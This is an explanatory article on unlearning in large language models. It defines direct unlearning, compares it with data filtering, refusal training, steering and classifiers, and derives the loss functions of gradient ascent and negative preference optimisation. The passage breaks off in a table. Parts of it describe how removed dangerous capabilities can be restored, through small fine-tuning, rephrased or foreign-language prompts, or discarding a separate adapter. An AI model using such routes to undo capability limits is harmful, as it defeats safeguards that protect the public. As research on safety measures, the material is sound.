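# Direct unlearning in language models: what it is, how it differs from other ways of removing capabilities, and whether fine-tuning undoes it

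## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning studies how to make a trained model lose something it learned in training, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, while keeping everything else. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a particularly hard case because a single model holds knowledge about almost every subject and nobody can point to where a given fact is stored. In one widely studied approach, *direct unlearning*, researchers update a finished model's weights using an objective defined on examples of what the model should forget. The term "direct unlearning" is not standardised, and researchers use "unlearning" on its own for several quite different things.

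### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its *weights* (or parameters) are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. Software splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

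Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted it. For language models the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, added up over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

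Here θ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the token at position *t*. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Direct unlearning uses the same procedure with a different objective.

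Developers do most of this work in *pretraining*, on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *Fine-tuning* is a later, much smaller round of training that adjusts the pretrained weights so that the model, for example, follows instructions or answers medical questions well. Developers routinely do such follow-up work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training.

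A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's *hidden representations*, and they can contain information that doesn't appear in the output. For example, they may encode that a question is about virology even when the model politely refuses to answer it.

### The ideal: a model that never saw the data

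The *forget set* *F* consists of examples that represent what the model should lose. The *retain set* represents what it must keep, and in the textbook case it is all of the training data *D* except *F*. Researchers judge unlearning against an ideal called the *retrained reference model*, which is a new model trained from scratch in the same way but without *F*.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the aim in terms of output distributions, meaning the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers to a prompt. If $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained reference and $p_u$ that of the unlearned model, then the task is to find

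$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{Dist}(p, p^*)$$

The goal is to find, among all the output distributions that a given method can reach (the set $\mathcal{P}$), the one closest to the reference. "Dist" can be any sensible measure of how far apart two distributions are. A model that still recites the forgotten text is far from $p^*$, and so is a model that lost its ability to use French during unlearning. How well a model still does everything it should not have forgotten is usually called its *utility*.

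Ideal unlearning removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set *F*, so the model may still get some examples in *F* right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model trained without them still gets the two circles right, because the remaining data has plenty of other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. One way to measure the extra knowledge is to take the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it and subtract the probability that it does so without training on it. The difference is large for a photograph of a cat labeled "chair", since no model would call that cat a chair without having trained on the picture. It is close to zero for an ordinary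 photograph of a cat, so the correct way to "forget" that picture is to leave the model unchanged.

So a score of zero on questions about the forget set can mean that a method has overshot the retrained reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make this point in *Position* about blanket refusal, which pushes such scores towards zero while moving the model further from that reference.

Training also involves chance, both in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so two retraining runs give two slightly different models. Formal definitions therefore compare distributions over models. Under *exact unlearning*, the models that come out of the unlearning procedure have the same distribution as those that come out of retraining. *Approximate unlearning* requires only that the two distributions lie close together. A common version borrows its yardstick from differential privacy, a mathematical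 theory of how much one record can affect a result. For every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives back the exact definition. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

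Retraining from scratch without the unwanted material trivially meets the exact definition, but it discards an expensive trained model and makes the developer pay for the computing again. The developer also has to find the material first. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

### From deletion requests to language models

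Triantafillou and colleagues trace the word "unlearning" to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 envisioned systems that could quickly and completely forget particular data and anything derived from it. The main push for unlearning came from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers commonly read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues caution in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this reading is still debatable. A model has no separate record of a person's data to delete, as a database does, and destroying the whole model because one person out of thousands objects would be extreme.

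Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* why a person's contribution can't simply be subtracted from a trained model. Each training update depends on all the updates before it, so one example affects every later update, and no efficient method can measure that effect in a deep network. They therefore limit how much of the training each example can affect. They split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote on the answer. Each shard is divided into slices that are added to training one at a time, and the program saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last copy saved before the example was used. The forgetting is exact because neither that copy nor the other models were trained on the example.

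Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by more than 19 points, although starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two points.

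That trade suits language models badly because their strength comes from training one big model on all the data together, and the scheme needs many copies of the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that developers must adopt the scheme before training, so it can't be used on models that already exist. Researchers have used the idea mainly for fine-tuning, where the amount of retraining is manageable.

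That leaves approximate unlearning, which usually guarantees less for language models than the word "approximate" suggests. Some approximate methods for simpler models are proven to produce a model within a stated distance of a retrained one. Most methods used on language models have no such proof, so researchers change the weights and then test whether the change worked, which Liu calls "empirical unlearning". Often they have no retrained model to compare against either. Qiu and colleagues observe that retraining is generally infeasible at this scale and that outsiders cannot see the training data, so the field has adopted a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve the rest.

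Unlearning can be a rough approximation of retraining even when retrained models are available for comparison. In a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, entrants had to make a small image model forget a set of face photographs, and the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained without those photographs. Liu reports that retraining scored about 0.19 on the organisers' measure, the winning entry about 0.12, and the simple baseline of raising the loss on those photographs about 0.06.

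### Forgetting examples and losing capabilities

People now want models to forget for three main reasons, and what counts as success differs between them.

Privacy was the original purpose of unlearning. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy and legal compliance as its most viable use, because the target is a particular record about a particular person. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, a model that never trained on someone's records may still infer that person's state of health from records of similar people and a few details in the prompt.

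Copyright concerns are usually about output that resembles a protected work too closely, which is a matter of judgement. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

The third aim is to remove a dangerous capability, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that, ideally, the model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when someone tries to extract the knowledge, prompts it in a foreign language, or fine-tunes it a little.

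No fixed list of documents contains a capability. A developer can delete files that are dangerous in themselves, but Bogen and colleagues note that a person could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry curriculum, and removing all of high-school chemistry would be absurd. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may also rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept.

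Triantafillou and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let *S* be the examples the researcher has, and let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the training data that express the behaviour. In *example-level* unlearning, the reference is a model trained without *S*. In *capability-level* unlearning, the reference is a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, but the researcher has only *S*, and the forgetting may not spread to the other examples. They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods that worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it contained only some.

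For a language model, even $S^{\text{full}}$ is not fully well defined. Researchers who work on someone else's pretrained model seldom know what was in its training data, and their forget set may contain documents that the model never saw. For very general abilities, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Somebody also has to decide how much the model should forget, such as whether a model that forgets bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is a policy question that can't be answered from the data.

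Deleting specific training data can also require removing a general capability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from a rival's system and must later delete them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model that only declines to repeat them keeps that improvement. Faithful deletion should reduce its mathematical ability to that of a model that never had the solutions.

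Both of these 2026 papers argue that "unlearning" is used for two different problems, but they disagree about which one should keep the name. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset and find other names for the rest, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call that deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the loss of a whole concept or behaviour. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word "unlearning" in a paper's title which reference model, if any, is meant.

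### Removal and suppression

A separate distinction is between *removal*, where the weights no longer hold the knowledge or capability, and *suppression*, where they still hold it but it does not show in ordinary use.

Suppose a local newspaper reported that a small town's bridge opened in 1894, but two language models both give the year as 1911. The first model wasn't trained on the newspaper and has no date for the bridge, so it produces a plausible one. The second was trained on the newspaper and later fine-tuned to give a different year when asked this question, but its weights still connect the bridge with 1894. If the question is put in Portuguese, or asks how old the bridge was in 1994, the second model may well answer correctly, while the first can still only guess.

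Whether a developer needs removal or suppression depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, whereas suppression may be enough to keep harmful answers from users. The difference matters more for an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, than for a model that users can only prompt. Even after removal, a user can paste the missing information into the prompt, and a capable model will reason with it as though it had never been removed.

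Nobody can look a fact up in the weights, so researchers have to infer removal from failed attempts at recovery. Almost any model can learn a fact if someone teaches it, so success in teaching it again proves little. Yoon and colleagues propose comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference, which never had the data. If harmless further training brings the answer back in the unlearned model but doesn't produce it in the reference, the unlearned model still had the knowledge.

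## What counts as direct unlearning, and what are the other ways to remove a capability?

A developer who wants a model without some dangerous capability can act well before unlearning becomes an option, and well after. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible measures into three layers, from the model's training data to the finished product.

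In the data layer, the developer decides what the model trains on. Data filtering removes the unwanted part of everything the developer can collect, while curation starts from a list of wanted abilities and gathers text only for those. The developer can also have another model write the training text. In the learning layer, the developer changes the model, by further training or by intervening in its hidden representations. In the system layer, the developer leaves the model unchanged and controls its inputs and outputs, for example with standing instructions before every conversation, classifiers that block requests or answers, and rules about which tools the model may use.

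Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish capability control from *alignment*, which means training a model to follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, and people exploit that by presenting a harmful request as a classroom exercise. They define capability control as setting limits that hold in every context, so detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits no matter who asked.

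Within the learning layer, they separate methods by the kind of supervision:

- *Demonstrations* show the model the wanted output. In refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to produce them.
- *Preference data* consists of judgements about which answer is better. Usually a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its scores then guide the training.
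- *Direct unlearning* works from a forget set and a retain set.

They also list adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model against a simulated attacker who keeps trying to bring the capability back. They say that training on demonstrations and preferences mostly suppresses a capability, while filtering and unlearning are meant to remove it, though they cite recent evidence that unlearning may not.

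Filtering and unlearning also differ in how much material the developer has to find. Filtering works only if it catches nearly every document that could teach the model the capability, because the model will train on whatever the filter misses. Unlearning can start from an incomplete set of examples, as long as they are the right ones, because the forgetting is supposed to spread to the rest. The experiments on partly identified corrupted data showed that it often doesn't.

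### A label without a settled definition

Researchers define unlearning differently. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) defines it as fine-tuning an already trained model to remove specific knowledge, capabilities or behaviours. It argues that dangerous knowledge and toxic language pose different problems because models represent them differently. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use "parametric unlearning" for attempts to remove something by changing a model's parameters, and add that a change in the parameters doesn't show that the attempt succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups filtering, localisation and unlearning under "capability suppression", and notes that people often call this whole field "unlearning".

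Under the working definition, a method must update a trained model's weights using a forget set to count as direct unlearning. This excludes data filtering, which happens before there is a trained model, and classifiers that screen answers, which leave the weights unchanged. It also excludes ordinary refusal training, because the examples used there represent a policy for handling requests rather than knowledge to be removed, although this distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

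This definition depends on the procedure, not the result. A method that only hides the knowledge still counts as direct unlearning, though it has failed if its designers wanted removal. Yoon and colleagues propose a stricter usage that defines the term by reference to a retrained model or a stated stand-in for one. Their usage makes claims clearer, but it would leave most of the methods that people have tested on dangerous knowledge without a common name. A common name is useful here because the question of whether these methods survive fine-tuning applies to the whole group.

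### Four ways of sorting the methods

Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether their designers intended to remove a capability or only suppress it. If a tester recovers the capability, that counts against a method intended to remove it, but a method intended only to stop ordinary users from seeing certain answers may still have done its job. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger likewise recommend that researchers state whether a method should remove information or make it harder to access.

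Classifying methods by their aims doesn't show what they do to the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies them by their results instead, using three levels. At the lowest level, the model no longer produces the forgotten material in response to normal prompts. At the middle level, the material also has less influence on the model's internal representations. At the highest, neither the outputs nor the representations contain anything attributable to the material. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level and calls the highest an open challenge. The same method can therefore be correctly called "removal" in a classification by aims and "suppression" in a classification by results.

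A classification by mechanism comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, who group twelve methods into three families:

- *Divergence-driven optimisation* pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model.
- *Representation misalignment* disturbs the hidden representations that the model computes for forget-set text.
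- *Rejection-based unlearning* trains the model to give an explicit rejection, such as "I don't know", when a question touches the forget set.

Fan and colleagues call the last family "targeted" because it specifies what the model should output instead, while the other two only specify what the model should move away from.

Grouping by mechanism is the most useful of these schemes for choosing a method or a test, because methods with similar mechanisms tend to fail in similar ways. For instance, a multiple-choice test can miss the effect of training a model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't offer that answer. But the scheme covers only methods that update parameters, so it can't help a developer decide between unlearning and filtering. A developer also can't tell from a method's family how well it resists attack. Four of the twelve methods include a feature meant to make the forgetting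 more robust, and these are spread across the first two families.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, groups measures by the kind of protection they offer. It puts data filtering, unlearning and distillation together as "capability limitation", since all three are meant to keep the model from having the knowledge at all. Refusal training goes under "behavioural alignment", which is meant to stop people drawing out a capability the model is assumed to have. Classifiers and access control have categories of their own. This grouping suits a company deciding how many independent defences it has, because two kinds of refusal training count as only one kind of protection.

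The Forum puts filtering and unlearning under one heading but doesn't claim they are equally strong. It describes unlearning and distillation as exploratory, warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore unlearned capabilities, and reports that developers rely more on measures they apply after deployment.

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* sorts the field by research agenda, with separate entries for unlearning and data filtering. The unlearning entry covers erasing knowledge from a trained model, which takes less compute than retraining it, but also intervening in pretraining so that the model never learns the material even when filtering is imperfect. Another entry, on making open-weight models resistant to tampering, also consists mainly of work on pretraining data. This grouping is a sensible guide to who works on what, because the same people often work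 on both pretraining and trained models with the same goal, though Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. However, evidence that a pretraining method resists fine-tuning doesn't show whether methods that start from a finished model do, even if both appear under "unlearning".

Surveys that sort methods by the part of the system involved have another problem, because their categories can overlap. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) divides methods into data-centric, parameter-centric, architecture-centric and hybrid ones. It classes gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, as data-centric because it resembles ordinary training with the objective reversed. It classes fine-tuning through small add-on matrices as parameter-centric. Gradient ascent run through such matrices would fit both categories, since the first label describes the objective and the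 second describes which parameters training may change.

### Three tests for placing a method

It helps to keep apart three properties that these schemes mix.

The first is **when the method acts**: before pretraining, during it, after it, or each time someone uses the model.

The second is **what signal it learns from**, which might be labels on documents, a forget set, examples of good behaviour, judgements about which answer is better, or the outputs of another model.

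The third is **what it changes**, which can be the data, the weights, the *activations* (the hidden representations the model computes for a particular input), or the system around the model.

Direct unlearning acts after pretraining, learns from a forget set and changes the weights. Refusal training differs only in its training signal. Filtering and localisation both rely on labels that mark some documents as unwanted. Filtering deletes those documents, while localisation trains on them but steers what the model learns from them into reserved parameters, which the developer later deletes. Some mislabelled documents do less harm this way because, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the reserved parameters would still absorb a capability from documents wrongly labelled harmless, provided there aren't too many. In 2025, Google DeepMind was still unsure whether localisation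 greatly reduces a model's general ability.

Detailed virology is a good test case because it is *dual-use*, meaning that people need it to develop vaccines but it could also help someone make a pathogen. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep general biology and medicine but lose detailed virology. The table shows how each approach would pursue that goal.

| Approach | When it acts | Signal it learns from | What it changes | What happens to detailed virology |
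|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Labels or keywords that mark unwanted documents | Training data | The developer deletes specialist virology papers, so the model never trains on them |
| Curation or synthetic data | Before a round of training | A description of the wanted abilities | Training data | The developer assembles biology texts that stop short of specialist virology |
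| Localisation | During pretraining, with a deletion afterwards | Labels on documents | Weights | Virology collects in reserved parameters, which the developer then deletes |
| Direct unlearning | After pretraining | A forget set of virology texts and a retain set of other texts | Weights | Training makes the model worse on the virology texts while holding its other abilities steady |
| Refusal training | After pretraining | Requests paired with refusals | Weights | The model learns to decline dangerous virology questions |
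| Preference training | After pretraining | Judgements about which answers are better | Weights | Refusals and safe answers earn higher scores than detailed ones |
| Knowledge editing | After pretraining | Facts paired with replacements | Selected weights | The model gives altered answers about particular viruses |
| Distillation into a specialised model | Once a capable "teacher" model exists | The teacher's outputs on permitted subjects | Weights of a new model | The new model learns medicine from the teacher without lessons in specialist virology |
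| Activation steering | During each answer, after some preparation | Examples used to find a direction in the activations | Activations | An added vector pushes the model away from virology answers while it runs |
| Input and output classifiers | During each request | Labelled requests and answers | The surrounding system | A separate model blocks the question or the answer |
| Access control | Before a person reaches the model | Information about who the user is | The surrounding system | A verified vaccine laboratory gets answers that the public does not |

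Every approach in the table has to separate useful biology from dangerous biology. Filtering distinguishes between documents, direct unlearning between two sets of examples, and refusal training between requests. Access control distinguishes between people, so it is the only approach in the table that can give a vaccine researcher and a member of the public different answers to the same question based on who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deleting all dual-use material would severely damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. For a dual-use subject, then, removing the knowledge for everyone may be the wrong aim, even if a developer could do it perfectly.

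Knowledge editing resembles direct unlearning because it also changes the weights of a trained model. Triantafillou and colleagues use the standard example of editing a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit should hold when the question is worded differently, so editing, like capability-level unlearning, has to generalize beyond the examples given. But an editor supplies a new answer and checks that the model gives it, whereas unlearning is supposed to leave the model as it would have been if it had never learned the old answer. Editing also changes individual facts, and Siddiqui and colleagues doubt that such local changes extend to a whole capability. Virology, for example, involves far more than a list of separate facts.

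A product may also store information about virology outside the model's weights. Many assistants search a library of documents before they answer, or save notes from earlier conversations. If that library holds the deleted papers, the assistant can retrieve them and answer as before. Xu and colleagues therefore define *system-level unlearning*, which covers the model together with its document stores, memories and copies, and includes a check that the material stays gone after later updates. Direct unlearning alone can satisfy a request for system-level unlearning only if the system consists of just the model.

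### Disputed cases

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, trains a model so that forget-set text produces hidden representations close to a random vector at a chosen layer. The later layers then receive little usable information, so the model's answers are wrong or garbled. Ren and colleagues call this suppression, while Yoon and colleagues call it obfuscation, arguing that a confused model doesn't behave like one that never saw the data. Fan and colleagues treat RMU as the leading example of one of their families of unlearning methods.

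RMU passes all three tests for direct unlearning because it acts on a trained model, uses a forget set and changes the weights. Ren and colleagues could still be right, since changing some weights can suppress knowledge that other weights still hold by blocking access to it. Recovery tests are needed to measure how much of the knowledge remains after RMU.

Training a model to say "I don't know" is harder to classify. Fan and colleagues count it as unlearning. By the criteria of Siddiqui and colleagues it looks like learning from demonstrations, and Yoon and colleagues would call it alignment. It uses the same mechanism as refusal training, in which the developer pairs a question with an approved reply and lowers the model's loss on that reply. The two differ in how the developer chooses the questions. Refusal training covers kinds of request that a policy forbids, so a model might explain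 to a student how a virus enters a cell but refuse someone who announces a plan to cause harm. "I don't know" training covers a body of knowledge, so the model is trained to say "I don't know" to both people.

Training a model to give a new reply to questions in the forget set counts as direct unlearning under the working definition, because the forget set determines what the model should lose. It is a borderline case, though. The objective rewards the new reply and may not include the correct answer, so nothing in the training directly weakens the link between the question and that answer. Unless evidence shows otherwise, it is reasonable to expect that the method suppresses the answer rather than removing it.

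Direct unlearning also overlaps with preference training. *Negative preference optimisation* adapts a formula from preference training, treating forget-set answers as rejected answers and using no preferred ones. A related method, direct preference optimisation, can serve the same purpose if the developer adds a refusal as the preferred answer. Fan and colleagues place negative preference optimisation in the divergence-driven family and direct preference optimisation in the rejection-based one, although the two formulas are similar. Both methods count as direct unlearning when the rejected answers come from a forget set.

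In *task-vector subtraction*, the developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and records how much each weight changed. These changes make up the task vector. Subtracting it from the original model moves each weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a weight was 0.50 in the original and 0.53 in the copy, its entry in the task vector is 0.03, and its value in the edited model is 0.47. Lizzo and Heck describe this procedure and credit it to Ilharco and colleagues.

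This method belongs with direct unlearning because it changes the weights after training, and the examples of unwanted material determine the whole change. It finds a direction by learning that material, then reverses it. A strict reader could still exclude the method because the edited model was never trained on an objective to forget. Lizzo and Heck note that subtracting one task can damage a similar one. Removing virology, for example, might damage immunology. Their own method estimates the overlap between tasks and preserves it.

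*Low-rank adapters* cause a different confusion, because they are a way of storing a change, whatever its purpose. The developer freezes a large matrix of weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 between them, so training needs far less memory. Siddiqui and colleagues count adapters as weight updates, which is mathematically correct, but an adapter can be used for direct unlearning, by training it to lower the probability of virology texts, or for refusal training, by training it on refusals.

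How the developer uses the adapter after training matters more. If the developer merges the adapter into the main weights, the result is a single changed model. If the developer instead distributes it as a separate file alongside the original weights, anyone can recover the original model by leaving that file out, with no further training. A separate adapter is therefore closer to an external filter, even though the training was identical.

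*Steering at inference* changes the model's activations, as RMU does, but the change lasts only while the model is running. The developer uses examples to find a direction associated with a capability, and software then pushes the activations along or against that direction during each answer. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss steering in the learning layer because finding the direction takes data and computation. They cite evidence that most such interventions work less well than simple prompting, and they say that steering can only suppress a capability because it leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore fails the third test for direct unlearning.

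A method by Ji and colleagues also leaves the main model's weights unchanged, but makes heavier use of the forget set. They train an assistant model to remember the unwanted material, then subtract its scores for each possible next token from the main model's scores. The combined system behaves as though it had forgotten the material, but anyone who obtains the main model alone still has access to all of it.

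The last case combines unlearning with distillation. After unlearning, some researchers copy the model, add noise to the copy's weights, and train this "student" to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The unlearning step passes all three tests, but the distillation step doesn't, because it trains on another model's outputs and doesn't use the forget set directly. Calling the whole procedure "unlearning" would attribute to direct unlearning any durability that comes from adding noise and retraining. A fair evaluation would measure how well the model resists relearning after each step.

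"Distillation" also has a second use within unlearning. Lizzo and Heck describe methods that train the original model to imitate a teacher that was never trained on the forget set, or one built to suppress it. These methods are direct unlearning because they change the model that held the knowledge, using the teacher to supply replacement behaviour for the forget set. The Frontier Model Forum instead describes distilling a new, specialised model that might be good at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The new model has nothing to unlearn if it never acquired that knowledge, though the Forum considers it unclear how well this keeps a harmful capability from being rebuilt.

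## How do methods that lower the probability of unwanted text work?

A direct way to make a model forget a text is to train it until it finds that text unlikely. Such training tends to damage the model's other abilities, so most methods balance two losses. Ren and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget loss falls as the model gives forget-set text a lower probability. The retain loss falls as the model predicts retain-set text better, or stays closer to its old behaviour on that text. The developer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If λ is 2, a rise of 0.1 in the retain loss cancels a fall of 0.2 in the forget loss. If λ is 0, the objective does not penalise damage to the rest of the model.

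### Gradient ascent

*Gradient ascent* takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and reverses its sign. Its forget loss is the average, over the forget set, of

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* is the text that should follow it. Lowering this quantity raises the ordinary loss, which gives the method its name. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models*, trace its use on language models to work by Jang and colleagues in 2023.

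The problem is that the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the forget loss further by making the passage less likely. Halving the passage's probability lowers the loss by about 0.7, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001.

The gradient is also largest when the model has the least left to forget. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the next token of the text has probability *p*, the gradient of log *p* with respect to that token's logit is 1 − *p*. In ordinary training, this gradient shrinks as the model learns, falling to 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. Gradient ascent reverses the gradient's direction, so its size grows from 0.01 for a memorised token to 0.999 when the token's probability has fallen to 0.001.

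In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a similar calculation to explain what they call *catastrophic collapse*. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 invented authors and remember the rest. The model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. It briefly came closer to a retrained model, then moved away.

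*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tested gradient ascent on a Qwen model with about seven billion parameters, using a set of planted facts. After a short run, the model still gave about 87 per cent of the facts. After runs at least four times as long, it scored zero on all 360 test questions. The audit was meant to measure whether the facts could still leak through the model's written reasoning, but the zero score gave no information about that.

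A developer can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to do so. Published results for gradient ascent vary accordingly. TOFU's utility score runs from 0 to 1, and a model before unlearning gets about 0.62. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a model forget 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, and its score fell to zero. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that kept a score of 0.63 when the task was to forget 10 per cent. But that model had forgotten little, since its answers about those authors had an overlap score of 0.59 with the correct ones, against 0.41 for a retrained model.

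Even with good timing, gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training, because it starts from the final weights, which also reflect everything the model learned after it saw the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a proof that in networks with more parameters than they need to fit their data, gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set but leaves the internal representations largely intact.

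### Adding a retain term

*Gradient difference* combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Each step is meant to make the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set.

Another retain term compares the model with its own earlier version. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single next-token prediction it is

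$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_{v} P_0(v) \log \frac{P_0(v)}{P_\theta(v)}$$

where $P_0$ is the original model and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose the original model gave three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the updated model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.085, and it would be zero if nothing had changed. Ordinary training on the retain set looks only at the token that actually came next, so it can reward the model for predicting the retain set better than before. The KL term penalises any change, including changes among tokens that didn't come next.

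Adding a retain term greatly reduces the damage to knowledge the model should keep, but does not prevent it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) tested several methods on MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget either news articles or Harry Potter books. On the news task, the original model scored 54.9 on questions about material it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent reduced that score to zero, while gradient difference, which adds a retain term, reduced it to 34.4. The forget loss still has no floor, so training can keep lowering the probability of the forget set even when this harms the retain set.

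### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss itself. Their method is *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), the adaptation of preference training that treats forget-set texts as rejected answers. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it:

$$r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + r^{b}\right)$$

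The developer chooses the temperature setting *b* (written β in the papers, where it is called the "inverse temperature"). At the start, *r* is 1, so the loss is about 1.39 if *b* is also 1. As *r* approaches zero, the loss falls toward its lower bound of zero.

The gradient shows what this changes. The original model is fixed, so the gradient of log *r* is the same as the gradient of log $P_\theta$. Since $r^b = e^{b \log r}$, the gradient of $r^b$ is $b\,r^b$ times the gradient of log $P_\theta$. The chain rule then gives

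$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\cdot\frac{b\,r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The factor $\nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the gradient used in gradient ascent. For each text, NPO therefore updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the update by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely.

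| Probability relative to the original model (*r*) | Weight when *b* = 1 | Weight when *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

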